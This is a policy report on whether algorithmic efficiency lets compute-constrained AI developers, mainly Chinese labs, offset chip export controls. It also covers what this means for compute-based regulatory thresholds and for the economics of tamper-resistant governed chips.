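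Companies that publish gain reputation and free improvements from outsiders, and a company that lacks the chips to serve users also gains when others host its model. Policies also change. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models in 2025, citing DeepSeek as a motive, while Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 and released most of the others. A company convinced that efficiency would take it past the American leaders would have good reason to keep its methods secret. DeepSeek publishes its methods, which suggests that it values something else more or doubts that secrecy would work for long.

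Released models and published methods help different groups. OpenAI has little use for the parameters of a weaker model, but they give a university or a start-up the head start shown in the table. Open release by constrained laboratories therefore narrows the gap between the leaders and everyone else, but does not necessarily bring those laboratories closer to the leaders.

### Epoch AI on closing a tenfold gap

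In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI examines whether a laboratory with a tenth of the frontier's compute can use it well enough to compete. The three routes it considers are inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and using the leaders' models. Each helps only if it raises the efficiency of compute-poor laboratories much more than that of compute-rich ones.

Poorer laboratories might be more inventive because they lose less when a training run fails, so they can try unusual designs that a company starting an enormous run has reason to avoid. Epoch AI counters that the leading laboratories have larger experiment budgets, pay higher salaries, and have produced inventions such as the Transformer and reasoning models. It concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute, which fits Barnett's estimates, but considers it significant that companies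 with a lot of compute produced them. It concludes that the poorer laboratories are probably slower to invent, if anything.

Developers can copy new algorithms quickly. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, academics built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months, knowing only the outline of the design. It scored 80.3 against AlphaFold 2's 90.2 on a standard contest measure and, by Epoch AI's estimates, used about half the compute. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique in about two weeks.

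The essay gives several reasons why this is not enough. A lab that understood a new method the day it was released would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu would not spend so much on experiments if they could just copy the results. The leaders also copy other labs. The essay also cites an economics paper which found that a 10 percent rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raises a company's market value by 2 to 3 percent, although it notes that market value is a poor stand-in for compute.

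Epoch AI finds that training on the leaders' outputs favors followers over leaders more than any other method it considers. Its weak guess is that this reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly this way, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. However, very small models trained this way lose much of the original model's ability, and the leaders can withhold their best systems.

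Overall, Epoch AI judges that compute-poor laboratories "probably can't fully make up for" a tenfold disadvantage. It says its evidence is limited, and it does not rule out that they could, especially if another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives.

The argument about asymmetry is sound, but the tenfold figure only roughly describes the real gap. Anthropic outspent MiniMax and Zhipu combined by more than ten to one, so each of them faces a gap well above tenfold. The largest Chinese companies may face a smaller one. The figure also covers all compute, whereas the evidence for the routes mostly concerns training, and a several-fold saving in training does not let a company serve more customers.

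### How far behind constrained developers have been

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it calculates how long ago the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model is on that day, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It never fell below four months and peaked at 14 in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. Every model at the frontier of the index in those years was American.

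More recent figures for open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, show a similar pattern. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. The average gap in score was eight points, which is about seven months of progress, not four, at the 14 points a year the frontier has gained since late 2024. Both figures can be right because the frontier moves in jumps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it by more than three points in November 2025, which opened a large gap in points that was only a few months old.

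Estimates of how far behind Chinese models are depend on the test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, from June 2026, cites an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. He found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen. A study that the US government released in May found a similar gap. Ihle suspects that Chinese laboratories train their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to. If he is right, those tests understate the gap by several months.

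Artificial Analysis, a research firm that ranks models on many tests, put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 fourth in June, about four months behind a comparable Western model. By late November its index gave 65 points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 to the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The firm had changed its method in the weeks before, and the Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, so part of the apparent decline comes from the new method. However, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of benchmarks for every year, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

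Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to nine months, and supports this with a six-to-seven-month gap that it treats as general. That gap comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with closed models on cybersecurity alone. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The article also presents this result as general, although the institute tested cyber skills.

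Stanford University's 2026 AI Index is the outlier. It called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", and Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But a percentage lead depends on where a scale starts. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scores only about 5 percent higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than eight months earlier.

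On most of these measures, the best Chinese or open models have trailed the leaders by three to ten months since late 2024.

### What a steady lag shows

People who think efficiency replaces chips cite this record because the Chinese laboratories have kept up despite the controls. Epoch AI instead guesses, in an essay, that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much and that this is why the capability gap has stayed about the same.

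A short calculation shows what each reading requires. Suppose performance depends only on effective training compute, the leader has ρ times as much as the follower, and both multiply theirs by G every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

lag = 12 × ln ρ / ln G

months. If ρ and G are steady, so is the lag. The follower needs no special talent for efficiency, only the same rate of improvement as everyone else.

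| Yearly growth in effective compute, G | What it assumes | Lag from a tenfold gap | Gap implied by a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Algorithms improve 3× a year and compute stays flat | 25 months | 1.9× |
| 12× | Algorithms improve 3× and compute grows 4× | 11 months | 4.3× |
| 40× | Algorithms improve 10× and compute grows 4× | 7.5 months | 8.6× |

The fourfold growth in compute matches the long-run trend for the largest training runs, whose compute doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. In the last row, a tenfold gap in compute accounts for nearly the whole measured lag. The Chinese laboratories do about twice as well as their compute would predict in the middle row, and about five times as well in the first. Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely enough to choose between the rows, so the length of the lag alone cannot show whether constrained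 developers are unusually efficient.

Individual models give some sign that trailing developers benefit from more than general algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150. At 3× to 10× a year, general algorithmic progress would take one to two years to save that much compute. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and one pair of models is weak evidence, but the comparison is consistent with the finding that catch-up progress is faster than frontier progress. It also fits Epoch AI's guess that learning from the leaders' models reduces the compute needed several-fold.

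Better algorithms partly substitute for compute here, but only because followers can copy the leaders. The developers who invented reasoning models had to spend compute searching for the method, and followers then reached the same level with much less. Copying shortens the followers' lag but cannot put them ahead, because there is nothing to copy beyond the frontier.

If the stronger claim is right, and scarcity itself makes constrained developers improve faster, the lag should keep shrinking while the compute gap stays constant. The lag fell sharply from its peak of 14 months in 2024, but reasoning models spread quickly in the same period and gave every developer a large, easily copied gain. Epoch AI's figures have shown no steady decline since. Its estimates of training compute suggest that the American lead in compute grew somewhat without a matching rise in the lag. This is the best evidence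 in the record for the substitution view, but it is weak because the largest American runs, such as xAI's for Grok 3 and Grok 4, were probably inefficient for their size.

A lag that stays constant in months can also become a larger gap in ability if progress speeds up. Non-reasoning models have improved by about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and at that pace a seven-month lag would equal 3.5 points. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, it equals about 8 points.

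Testing whether compute sets the lag requires the compute gap to change while the leaders' algorithms spread as before. Epoch AI thinks that the American data-centre boom and the export controls could widen the compute gap in the near term. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be growing, and the delays that Chinese laboratories have forecast since the November 2026 rule also suggest that it may be. If the lag grows with the compute gap, then compute was setting it all along. If it stays near seven months while the leaders train with twenty or thirty times as much compute, constrained developers will have found efficiency gains that their rivals could not match.

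## Capability thresholds that efficiency brings within reach

A developer that stays seven months behind the leader still has a much better model each year than the year before. If a government mainly wants its own companies to stay ahead, only the seven-month gap matters. But governments also restrict chips to keep particular abilities away from particular people, such as expert help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. Someone who wants that help needs only a model good enough to provide it, and that threshold does not rise when other models improve.

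In *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, Hampton (2025) distinguishes between worries about relative and absolute capability. Hampton argues that if the United States also wants to stop China from reaching certain capabilities at all, algorithmic progress could let China reach them despite the chip bans.

An efficiency gain shared by all developers may leave the rank of a developer short of compute unchanged, but it still reduces the compute that developer needs to reach a fixed capability, no matter how far ahead richer rivals get. Given enough time, efficiency gains can fully replace the missing chips for reaching that capability.

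### The delay that a compute limit buys

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes K FLOP when a developer first manages it, and that an actor under the controls can use only K/G. G is the factor by which the actor falls short (in the earlier formula for the lag between developers, it stood for growth in effective compute). If better algorithms divide the compute needed by r every year, then after t years the capability takes K/rᵗ. The actor can reach it when K/rᵗ = K/G, which gives

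t = ln G / ln r years.

If the capability first requires 10²⁶ FLOP and the actor has 10²⁵, then G is 10. At r = 3, the requirement falls to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. The actor can meet it about a month later. The table gives the delay in months for several shortfalls and for the main published rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed, r | What the rate describes | 4× short | 10× short | 100× short |
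|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| 6× | Mostly pre-training, without distilled models | 9 | 15 | 31 |
| 16× | Catch-up progress, median | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| 60× | Catch-up progress, weighted average | 4 | 7 | 13 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of G, so it lengthens slowly as controls tighten. Halving an actor's compute adds nearly eight months if algorithms improve 3× a year, but only two months if they improve 60×. The formula assumes that the actor's compute stays constant. If it grows, r is multiplied by the annual growth factor, so an actor whose compute doubles every year while algorithms improve 3× closes a tenfold gap in 15 months instead of 25.

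### Which rate applies to whom

The fastest rates, 16× and 60×, come from models whose developers could read published methods, and many of those developers could also train on text written by stronger models. An actor that can do both should expect a delay near the bottom of the table.

The 3× and 6× rows better fit an actor that can read papers but cannot use its rivals' models, since those estimates mostly leave out the gains from training on stronger models' outputs. American companies' efforts to block distillation push Chinese laboratories towards these slower rates, though the laboratories can still learn from one another's open models.

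No published rate describes an actor that is also cut off from other people's methods. The 3× figure reflects the combined work of the whole field, so an isolated laboratory would presumably improve more slowly and take longer than 25 months to close a tenfold gap. But few actors are that isolated, because papers already on the internet remain available.

All these rates probably overstate how fast a particular actor would progress. The catch-up rates track the most efficient models in the world, which a single group is unlikely to match every time. The compute figures also leave out experiments. The rates come from general benchmarks, but help with a weapon may depend more on specialist knowledge, where DeepSeek says its efficient models still trail much larger ones.

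A large exception in the other direction is the release of an open model that already has the dangerous capability. Anyone can then download it, so the formula no longer matters. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber skills, and that is the relevant delay for most people who might misuse such skills.

### Laws that count training compute

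Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such models count as posing systemic risk, and their providers have additional duties. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. New York's law also uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

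Compute is a convenient stand-in for capability because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when the model's abilities are still unknown. Efficiency gains weaken the link between the two. Pilz and colleagues describe GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 had matched the improved GPT-4o after pre-training with roughly a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the much stronger V4-Pro took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train, so whether the European presumption covers it may depend on how much compute post-training added. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5 was below California's threshold.

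If a capability took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, it would take 3.7 × 10²³ after three years of progress at 3× a year. At 16× a year it would take 2.4 × 10²¹, though that rate was measured over only two years and may not last three.

Companies also keep using more compute, so ordinary models cross the thresholds too. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover models that are no longer exceptional and miss capable ones that took less compute.

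The European Commission says it may update the compute threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models", which means raising it as training runs grow. But a law meant to catch every model with a fixed dangerous capability would have to lower the threshold each year, because more efficient algorithms reach that capability with less compute, so a change that serves one aim works against the other.

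### How the thresholds can change

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, as reprinted by the data-protection firm DATUREX, requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

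The Commission does not appear to have changed the figure since. The EU's July 2026 amendments delayed many other duties but kept those for the largest general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. On 23 November, the independent scientists who advise the EU on these models discussed what to work on first. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control among the topics, but not the compute threshold.

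California requires a yearly review, and the state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. But the department only advises, so any change needs a new law, according to a separate California Assembly analysis. Between reviews, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and by 94 percent if it improves 16×.

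Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's limited scope but similarly criticizes its threshold, arguing that it will miss powerful models trained with less compute while still covering older, inefficient ones. The article assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months. Estimates for language models put the doubling time at about half that, so the problem is probably more urgent than the article suggests.

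### Whether the delay is worth having

The best argument for a compute limit that only delays a capability is that defenders can use the time. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to reach most dangerous capabilities first. If those developers test their models thoroughly and share what they find, governments are warned before the capability spreads and can tighten controls on laboratory equipment and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Companies can also use the leading models to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them.

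Critics can reply that this delay is too short for governments to respond. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable 25 months later, in August 2026. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute needed for a capability would reach it in the same 25 months. At 16× a year, it would take ten months. Governments may also start late, because developers do not always discover a dangerous ability before they release a model.

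An open letter to EU leaders, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argues that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities this year. If open models follow four to seven months later, a legislature has little time to react, but a software company can fix many flaws in that period. The value of the delay therefore depends on how long the particular defence takes to build.

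Some dangers may have no adequate defence, however long the delay. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable program for predicting protein structures may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Extra time also helps much less against a model that nobody can control, because defenders could not safely use an even stronger model against it. A cautious leading developer might refuse to deploy such a model, but efficiency gains would keep lowering the compute that a less careful developer needs to build one.

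Some dangerous models never needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues put AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, at 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A limit on large training runs would not have affected it, even without further algorithmic progress.

### Small actors and large ones

Supporters of compute limits can answer that most malicious groups are small, and that algorithms improve more slowly for small training runs. In experiments using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, Patel and Han found efficiency gains of 1.57× a year. At that rate, closing a tenfold gap takes about five years. A person limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP who needs 10²⁵ would wait about 13 years for the millionfold gain at 3× a year, and about 31 years at 1.57×.

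This is a good reason not to apply headline rates to everyone, but it offers less protection than it seems to. A person with so little compute would download a model or pay for access to one rather than train their own. The actors most likely to train their own are governments and companies. One that is ten times short of 10²⁶ FLOP still has 10²⁵, enough to get most of the benefit of methods that work best at large scale.

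Compute also limits how many copies of a dangerous model an actor can run at once, so a government that controls access to large clusters could prevent widespread use even after a capability has spread. Much of the world's AI compute belongs to a few cloud companies, which could check their customers' identities and shut down harmful models. Amazon's cloud service, for example, stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Defenders with more chips could also run many more copies of their own models.

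Hampton argues that this kind of limit makes it less practical to spread a model but does not prevent its initial development, and that running each copy takes far less compute than training did. A single harmful act can also cost little: the MIRI researcher who estimated the catch-up rates cites a study in which language models developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. Limits on running models therefore matter most for harms that need many copies working at once, such as attacks on thousands of companies. They do little against a weapon recipe, because a malicious user needs to obtain it only once.

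### Lowering the thresholds over time

The simplest response is to lower legal thresholds as algorithms improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, proposes regular reviews and continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups. It does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. To track a fixed capability, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of r each year.

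Regulators do not know r well enough to adjust the threshold accurately. After two years, a threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP should be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ if r is 3, and about 3.9 × 10²² if r is 16. If they choose the higher threshold and progress is fast, they miss dangerous models. The lower threshold could cover many harmless developers, eventually including university laboratories. Companies also need to know in advance which rules apply to them, and Bertuzzi describes the conflict between adaptability and predictability as an early test for the Act.

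Smaller training runs are also harder to detect. A cluster small enough to fall outside Washington's November 2026 rule could complete a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP within weeks. A government that lowered its legal threshold to that level would need to monitor many more data centres, including much smaller ones.

### Triggers based on capability

A law could instead apply when a model shows a dangerous ability, however much compute it took. This avoids the problem of estimating r. The EU already has a version of this rule, under which the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk based on capability tests, the number of users and the tools the model can operate. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, supports the reasoning behind this approach, criticizing one-dimensional compute thresholds as a departure from the AI Act's original principle of technological neutrality.

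Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer can estimate its compute in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training, which would be impossible if the rule depended only on test results. Tests can also miss abilities that users later discover. Pilz and colleagues explain that measures such as a model's prediction error improve smoothly with compute, but useful abilities can appear abruptly.

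Regulators would also have to trust the evaluation results. According to the open letter that Uuk summarizes, the most demanding European duties rest on providers' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to verify both compute use and evaluation results. Neither compute thresholds nor capability tests reach an actor that trains in secret, but compute at least gives officials something physical to look for. A sensible law would therefore use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties apply. European law already comes close to this, but it still selects models using a compute threshold from 2023.

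### Limits on algorithmic research

The remaining option is to slow the efficiency gains themselves. By the delay formula, if restrictions on research and publication cut r from 16 to 3, the delay for an actor with a tenfold compute shortfall would rise from 10 months to 25. With r still at 16, governments relying on chip controls alone would have to create a shortfall of about 330-fold to get the same delay.

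The mildest version restricts publication. Pilz and colleagues recommend that developers not publish the parameters of advanced models, since nobody can undo a release, and instead give access only to responsible researchers. That would prevent direct downloading and slow distillation, but fewer outsiders could examine a model for faults. Developers could also keep new training methods secret. But Chinese laboratories publish more of their methods than the leading American companies do, so American restrictions would not affect the most open source of new methods. Rivals can also work out a secret method, as they did with OpenAI's o1.

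Pilz and colleagues also suggest that governments prepare for moratoria on specific areas of research, in case AI makes it easy for individuals to cause great harm or models become impossible to control. MIRI went further in 2025 by proposing an international agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or that makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban matters because efficiency gains let developers build stronger models within a fixed limit on FLOP.

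The main objection is that governments could not reliably detect banned research. Barnett estimates that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations he studied. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but to detect work on that scale they would have to watch individual researchers, which is far more intrusive. Many efficiency methods also have ordinary uses, such as making a translation service cheaper, so a broad ban would burden people who pose no danger.

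The agreement would also need nearly every capable country to take part. Pilz and colleagues warn that a pause works best while only a few actors have the capability, and that rising efficiency gives more actors that capability the longer the pause lasts. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

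## How efficiency changes the value of breaking a governed chip

Export-law and treaty limits that rely on tracking or locking chips fail if owners can easily defeat the protections. *Tamper resistance* is the money and time needed to defeat them. No chip can withstand unlimited effort, so designers have to decide how much resistance is enough.

### The cheapest-alternative benchmark

A natural benchmark is that breaking a governed chip should cost more than the attacker's cheapest other way to get the same compute. Suppose smugglers sell unprotected chips for $40,000 each, while buying an equally fast governed chip and defeating its protections costs $60,000. A sensible attacker would buy the smuggled chips, so doubling the strength of the governed chip's protections would not reduce the attacker's compute.

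Published work on governed chips uses a similar but slightly different benchmark. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, separates commercial attackers, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. Against the first two, protections need only make circumvention "more expensive than compliance". Against a state, they should leave evidence that an inspector can find later. Comparing circumvention with compliance makes sense for a company that wants to avoid a licence fee. But a developer that is not allowed to have the chips can comply only by going without them, so it is more useful to compare circumvention with its other sources of compute.

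Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list some of those sources. An actor could secretly make powerful chips without the protections or stockpile legal chips that lack them. They use the list to work out what inspectors should look for and don't compare the costs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets the looser aim of reducing the number of smuggled chips that work and making unauthorized use more costly over time.

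*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stronger protection, with enclosures that could resist even highly motivated states, since rival governments would have to trust the same device. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) says the protection needed depends on the setting. Where inspectors can visit occasionally, it may be enough that tampering leaves permanent marks.

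The cheapest-alternative benchmark also changes as governments act on the alternatives. Higher black-market prices and the November rule on renting abroad both make breaking a governed chip more attractive, so protection that was enough in 2025 may now be too weak. If protections spread to all new chips, smuggling will stop being a separate route to the newest chips, because smuggled ones will need breaking too.

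Domestic chips could push the benchmark down again. The bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. But a large market share could also reflect a lack of imports. The benchmark depends on how much compute an attacker can buy from those chipmakers, and at what price.

### Whether efficiency belongs on the list

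If better algorithms let a developer build the same model with fewer chips, efficiency research looks like another alternative to breaking governed chips, and often a cheap one. A chip designer might then conclude that the chips need little protection.

A developer that gets enough smuggled, rented or domestic chips has less reason to break governed ones. Efficiency research adds no compute, so it doesn't replace tampering in the same way. A developer can do both, and better algorithms let it get more out of every chip it breaks.

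Suppose an actor holds 4 units of unrestricted compute and wants 10 units of effective compute. With algorithmic efficiency A, it needs 10/A physical units, so it is short by 10/A − 4. If it instead wants to match a rival that holds 10 physical units and uses the same algorithms, the rival has 10A units of effective compute and the actor has 4A, so the actor is short by 6 physical units whatever A is.

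| Efficiency | Actor's effective compute | Units it lacks for a fixed target of 10 | Rival's effective compute | Units it lacks for parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 20 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 6 |

A 2.5-fold efficiency gain replaces all the missing chips if the actor is aiming for the fixed target, but none if it is trying to match the rival, unless it can keep its method from the rival. If the rival also buys more chips, the shortfall grows.

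### What happens if designers count it anyway

In a hypothetical example of the mistake, smuggled compute costs $10 million a unit. Research that raises efficiency from 1 to 2 costs $10 million, and reaching 2.5 costs $40 million in total, because the easy gains come first.

Doubling efficiency cuts the fixed-target actor's shortfall from 6 units to 1, so research seems to replace compute for $2 million a unit, a fifth of the smugglers' price. A designer who counts research as the cheapest alternative might decide that breaking a chip needs to cost only a little more, say $3 million a unit. The table shows what each route would then cost.

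| Route | To reach 10 units of effective compute | To match the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggle every missing unit | $60 million | $60 million |
| Break chips for every missing unit | $18 million | $18 million |
| Double efficiency, then smuggle the rest | $20 million | $70 million |
| Double efficiency, then break chips for the rest | $13 million | $28 million |
| Raise efficiency to 2.5 | $40 million | Does not close the gap |

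The actor seeking parity breaks chips because that costs less than a third as much as smuggling. The fixed-target actor's cheapest plan combines research with one unit of broken chips, because replacing that last unit with research would cost another $30 million. Breaking chips remains the cheapest source of compute for both actors unless it costs more than $10 million a unit, which is what smugglers charge.

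Efficiency can also make existing protection too weak. Suppose an actor has no other way to get more compute, breaking governed chips costs $10 million a unit, and reaching a fixed target is worth $24 million to the actor, while falling short is worth nothing. At efficiency 1, reaching the target would cost $60 million, so the actor gives up. At efficiency 2, it needs only one unit, so breaking chips is worth the $10 million. At 2.5, it has no reason to break any. The danger is greatest just before algorithms become efficient enough to make the chips unnecessary.

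The actor seeking parity never reaches that last stage. As in the earlier derivation, the value of a broken chip to this actor depends on how quickly additional effective compute loses value. If value grows with the square root of effective compute, three years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year would make each extra chip about five times as valuable (√27 ≈ 5.2). If value levels off quickly, the chip loses most of its value. A designer has to choose the protection before the chip ships, without knowing which case will hold.

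### How many chips an attacker has to break

Ansari argues that attacks on individual chips do not scale, so defeating thousands of them one by one is economically implausible even for very capable states, which have the best laboratories. This is reassuring only if the attacker needs thousands of chips.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a developer could get the same result in the same training time two years later with about 230 chips. At 16× a year, the median rate for catch-up progress, the developer would need only 8 by the same calculation, though the real number would be higher because 8 chips can't hold a model of V3's size in memory. Still, a developer with a fixed goal that takes thousands of chips now can need only hundreds within a few years.

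The value of breaking a governed chip depends as much on the attacker's goal as on algorithmic efficiency. Aarne and Petrie estimate that breaking rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips. A few would be enough to run or fine-tune a model against the rules on a small scale, and copying a powerful model out of a protected system might take only one. Efficiency makes the biggest difference to AI development. A design meant to keep a model from leaking has to secure every chip from the start.

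Using fewer chips also makes an attacker harder to catch. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, for signs that someone compromised them during production. At that rate, the chance of catching at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which they calculate as 63 percent when n is 1,000.

In the worked example, let one unit of compute be 1,000 chips. At efficiency 1, the fixed-target actor needs 6,000 compromised chips, and inspectors would have a 99.8 percent chance of catching at least one. At efficiency 2, it needs only 1,000, and its chance of escaping detection rises from about 1 in 400 to more than 1 in 3. Inspectors would have to test six times as large a share of devices to restore the original odds. The parity seeker still needs 6,000 compromised chips, so its chance of escaping detection does not improve.

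Better algorithms can also discourage an actor from breaking chips if most of the cost is incurred once. Ansari thinks the more serious threat from a state is a single compromise that carries over to an entire production run. If that costs $30 million once and little per chip afterwards, an actor that needs 6 units pays about $5 million for each, and one that needs 1 pays the full $30 million. Efficiency gains that cut a fixed-target actor's need from 6 units to 1 would discourage it from trying, but they would not discourage the parity seeker, whose shortfall stays at 6. A designer should therefore divide a one-time cost by the needs of the largest likely attacker, which gives a much lower cost per unit than an average attacker would face.

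### When efficiency is the better choice

There is a good case that real developers will mostly choose research over tampering, even if research supplies no compute. Many of them have fixed goals and little money. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, more of them find the capability worth having. Many can wait, at almost no cost, until published methods let them achieve it on chips they already own.

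Efficiency research also looks cheaper than breaking chips to an AI company that already employs researchers. Breaking chips takes specialists and equipment that such a company does not normally have, and a failed attempt can destroy hardware it cannot replace. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that protections could respond to tampering by deactivating the chip or deleting data. A company with few chips has more to lose from this than one with many.

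Smuggling chips also carries a risk of getting caught that algorithmic research does not. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for a chip-authorization system, describes two cases. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people in August 2025 with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China, and police arrested the owner of a Californian server business in October 2026 over shipments allegedly worth more than $300 million.

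Now suppose that any smuggling or tampering in the example carries a 10 percent chance of a $300 million loss, an expected penalty of $30 million. With the weak protection of $3 million a unit, the fixed-target actor's best plan that includes breaking chips costs $43 million. Research alone costs $40 million, so the actor now obeys the rules. For an actor like this, efficiency can substitute for ungoverned compute, and light chip protection is enough.

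Breaking chips would now cost the parity seeker $48 million, and smuggling them would cost $90 million. Research cannot bring it to parity, so it still breaks chips if catching up is worth more than $48 million to it.

How much the penalty deters people in practice is uncertain. The exports in the Los Angeles case allegedly ran for nearly three years, from October 2022 to July 2025, before anyone was charged. *5G CATS* points out that investigators reconstructed such cases from shipping and payment records months or years later. The defendants were in California, and an American court would find it much harder to reach an engineer who unlocks chips in a Chinese data centre. Petrie and colleagues expect ordinary deterrence to fail against powerful states that can resist punishment.

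The developers with the most to gain from breaking a governed chip also tend to judge their success against rivals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that secretly evading the rules could bring large economic or military advantages, and an advantage is always relative to someone else. Lack of money should push Chinese start-ups towards research, but they need new models to attract investors. Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar told Hindustan Times that for them "stalling out is an existential risk". Efficiency research hasn't stopped them from renting restricted chips, but that is weak evidence about whether they would tamper with chips. According to Ansari, chips that shut themselves off are still at the research stage, so nobody has yet seen how laboratories would treat them.

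### Choosing a level of protection

A designer selling one chip to everyone cannot tell which buyers have fixed goals, so it is safer to leave efficiency out of the benchmark and count only sources of compute. The extra development need not cost much by the industry's standards. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million and that a tamper-evident enclosure could be developed in one to three years. The higher figure is about 0.1 percent of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue.

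That budget leaves out other costs. Enclosures have to let in cooling and very fast links between chips, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. A designer may therefore misjudge the cost of breaking a chip by far more than the difference between two benchmarks. Controls can also be too strict. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's domestic innovation, while lenient ones allow persistent circumvention.

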